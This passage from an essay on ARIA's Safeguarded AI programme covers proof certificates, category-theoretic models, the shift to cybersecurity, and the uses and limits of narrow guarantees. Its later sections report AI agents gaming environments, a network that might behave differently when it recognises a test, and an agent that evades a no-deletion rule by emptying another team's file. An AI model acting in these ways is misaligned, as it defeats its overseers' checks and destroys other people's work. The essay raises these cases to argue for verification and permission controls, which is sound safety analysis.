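Category theorists have also worked on safety without addressing the network's internals. They describe the system an AI works in, state what must not happen there, and look for a proof that it won't. The main sponsor is ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's original aim, as quoted by Baez, was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific models and mathematical proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents.

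In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that such a proof needs a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, a specification of acceptable behaviour, and a certificate. The certificate is evidence that the modelled system meets the specification.

For example, a room with a neural thermostat might be required to stay within 2 degrees of a target temperature. In the model, the room's distance from the target halves each minute, and the network's corrections then add an error of at most 1 degree. If the distance is at most 2 degrees now, then a minute later it is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 degrees, so a room that starts within the limit stays within it forever. A checker can verify this certificate by confirming the arithmetic and the bound on the network's errors, without understanding how the network chooses its corrections.

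For a power grid or an aircraft, finding a certificate is much harder than checking one. Ammann proposes having AI systems search for the certificate, which may be a second neural network that they train, and keeping the checker small enough for people to trust.

Ammann turns to category theory because describing a real system takes several kinds of model. A power grid has switches that are on or off, currents that vary continuously, and demand that is partly random. Engineers use a separate notation for each. Ammann is betting that all of these models are diagrams in the categorical sense, collections of objects related by rules, so that one framework can represent them all and derive facts about the whole from facts about the parts. The hoped-for result is something like the relational model of 1970, the theory most databases are still based on.

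The table lists some of the projects, with descriptions Baez collected in 2025. Their status comes from the September 2026 list in ARIA's *Funded projects*, where "closed" does not necessarily mean that a project failed.

| Lead | Aim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Myers, Topos Research UK | a shared framework for modelling the environment in which an AI system operates | active |
| Capucci, independent | a logic that connects different specification languages | active |
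| Staton, University of Oxford | bounds on the probability of unsafe behaviour when exact probabilities are unknown | active |
| Hadzihasanovic, Tallinn University of Technology | diagrams for systems that switch between modes of operation | active |
| Zanasi, University College London | complete sets of equations for diagrams of random processes | closed |
| Master and Mihejevs, Glaive | a programming language for categorical constructions | closed |

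In the framework, a neural network is a continuous function, one component among others. None of these projects derives the network's layers from a monad.

### ARIA's change of course

The programme has changed much since Baez wrote. It had set aside £18 million to train specialised AI systems to use its tools, but ARIA moved that money into the tools themselves. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway.

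It also dropped a planned second round of work on physical systems such as energy grids and turned to cybersecurity. The original plan was to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than as a general chatbot. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page says that events had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

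ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, with targets ranging from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. A related call offered teams £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build security-critical components ready for real use, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice. The programme ends in late 2027. Its focus has shifted from making AI safe to using AI to make other software safe, a narrower and probably more achievable aim.

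Software also suits the method because a program is a mathematical object, so the model can be exact. The AI that writes the program can remain a black box. If the AI supplies a proof with the code, a small trusted checker can verify it. Dalrymple pointed out that the checker's feedback is much harder for an AI to game than a set of tests, because a proof covers every case.

The specification can still be wrong. Suppose someone specifies only that a sorting program's output must be in order. A program that always returns the empty list provably satisfies this, so the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Programmers know to include both requirements because they have long experience with sorting. Ammann accepts that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions. Part of the programme therefore funds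 tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions.

Some specifications also contain value judgements. Ammann suggests, for example, limiting how much an AI system may raise the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. If a grid fails in 2 per cent of winters without an AI controller, a limit of 0.1 percentage points would allow failure in 2.1 per cent of winters with one. A regulator cannot use a proof to decide whether that increase is acceptable, or to whom. ARIA funds separate work on how the people affected might take part in such choices.

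### Why a narrow guarantee can still help

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks one broad claim into narrower ones and supports each of them, so a guarantee can be useful even if it establishes only one of the narrower claims.

The thermostat's safety case has four branches: the room starts within 2 degrees of the target, its distance from the target halves each minute, the network adds an error of at most 1 degree, and the thermometer is accurate. If the network's correction is the only source of that error, clipping the correction to between −1 and 1 settles the third branch by construction. The bound then holds for all weights, so it still holds after retraining even if nobody understands the network, and engineers can spend their time measuring the room.

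Such a bound also avoids the problem with Fable 5.2. A network that could recognise a test might make smaller corrections during it, but it could never make one larger than 1 degree.

The best practical precedent is HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. According to Ammann, its formally verified components withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. One of them was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may access. Isolation between programs is a narrower property than the safety of the whole helicopter, which nobody had proved, but it was worth proving because so many attacks depend on breaking it.

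Evidence on cheating agents supports the same conclusion. Thaman reduced exploits with simple changes that hardened the environment, and did not need to change the agents or define cheating in general. The rate of exploits fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7 per cent, implying rates of about 6.5 per cent before the changes and 0.8 per cent after. The agents completed as many tasks as before.

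### How a narrow guarantee can mislead

The first argument against making a safety claim is that sellers can easily replace the property that was proved with a different one that buyers want. In a sales brochure, "invariant to race" becomes "fair", and "obeys the laws of Boolean algebra" becomes "reasons correctly". Someone who hears that a system is mathematically verified may also test it less, in which case the guarantee has made things worse.

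The failures that the construction rules out may be a small part of the risk. Suppose a hospital's network misses 1,000 tumours a year, 20 of them because of how the patient lay in the scanner. Perfect rotation invariance would prevent at most those 20. The network would still miss at least 980, so patients would be worse off if the hospital chose it for its guarantee over an ordinary network that missed 900.

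A proof may also concern a different system from the one in use. The thermostat's certificate assumes that the distance halves each minute. If someone leaves a window open and the distance shrinks only to 0.8 of its previous value, the bound becomes 0.8 × 2 + 1 = 2.6 degrees, and the certificate no longer applies, although the arithmetic in the original proof is still correct. Ammann raises a related problem for regulators, who need good reason to believe that a vendor's proof is about the product in front of them. Britain has no settled way to establish this. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists independent verification of safety claims and safety evidence before release among the gaps it found in AI regulation.

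The most serious objection is that an agent, unlike a physical disturbance such as a draught, searches for ways to reach its goal and may find a weak point in the certificate. For example, if a rule forbids an agent under pressure to free up disk space from deleting another team's file, the agent can overwrite the file with an empty one. This frees the space without breaking the rule, but the other team still loses its work. Thaman found that models with almost no exploits on standard tasks had higher rates on harder variants, where an honest solution is more difficult to find. Blocking one exploit may therefore shift some of the cheating to another.

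Yet the testers who attacked the helicopter were also searching for weak points, and the verified components held. The two cases differ in what the property covers. seL4 controls every program's access to memory, so an attacker inside one program cannot bypass it in software, provided the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. A rule against deletion blocks only one of several commands that can destroy a file. A permission system that denies the agent all write access to other teams' files blocks the others too, without requiring a theory of the agent's goals or how its layers work.
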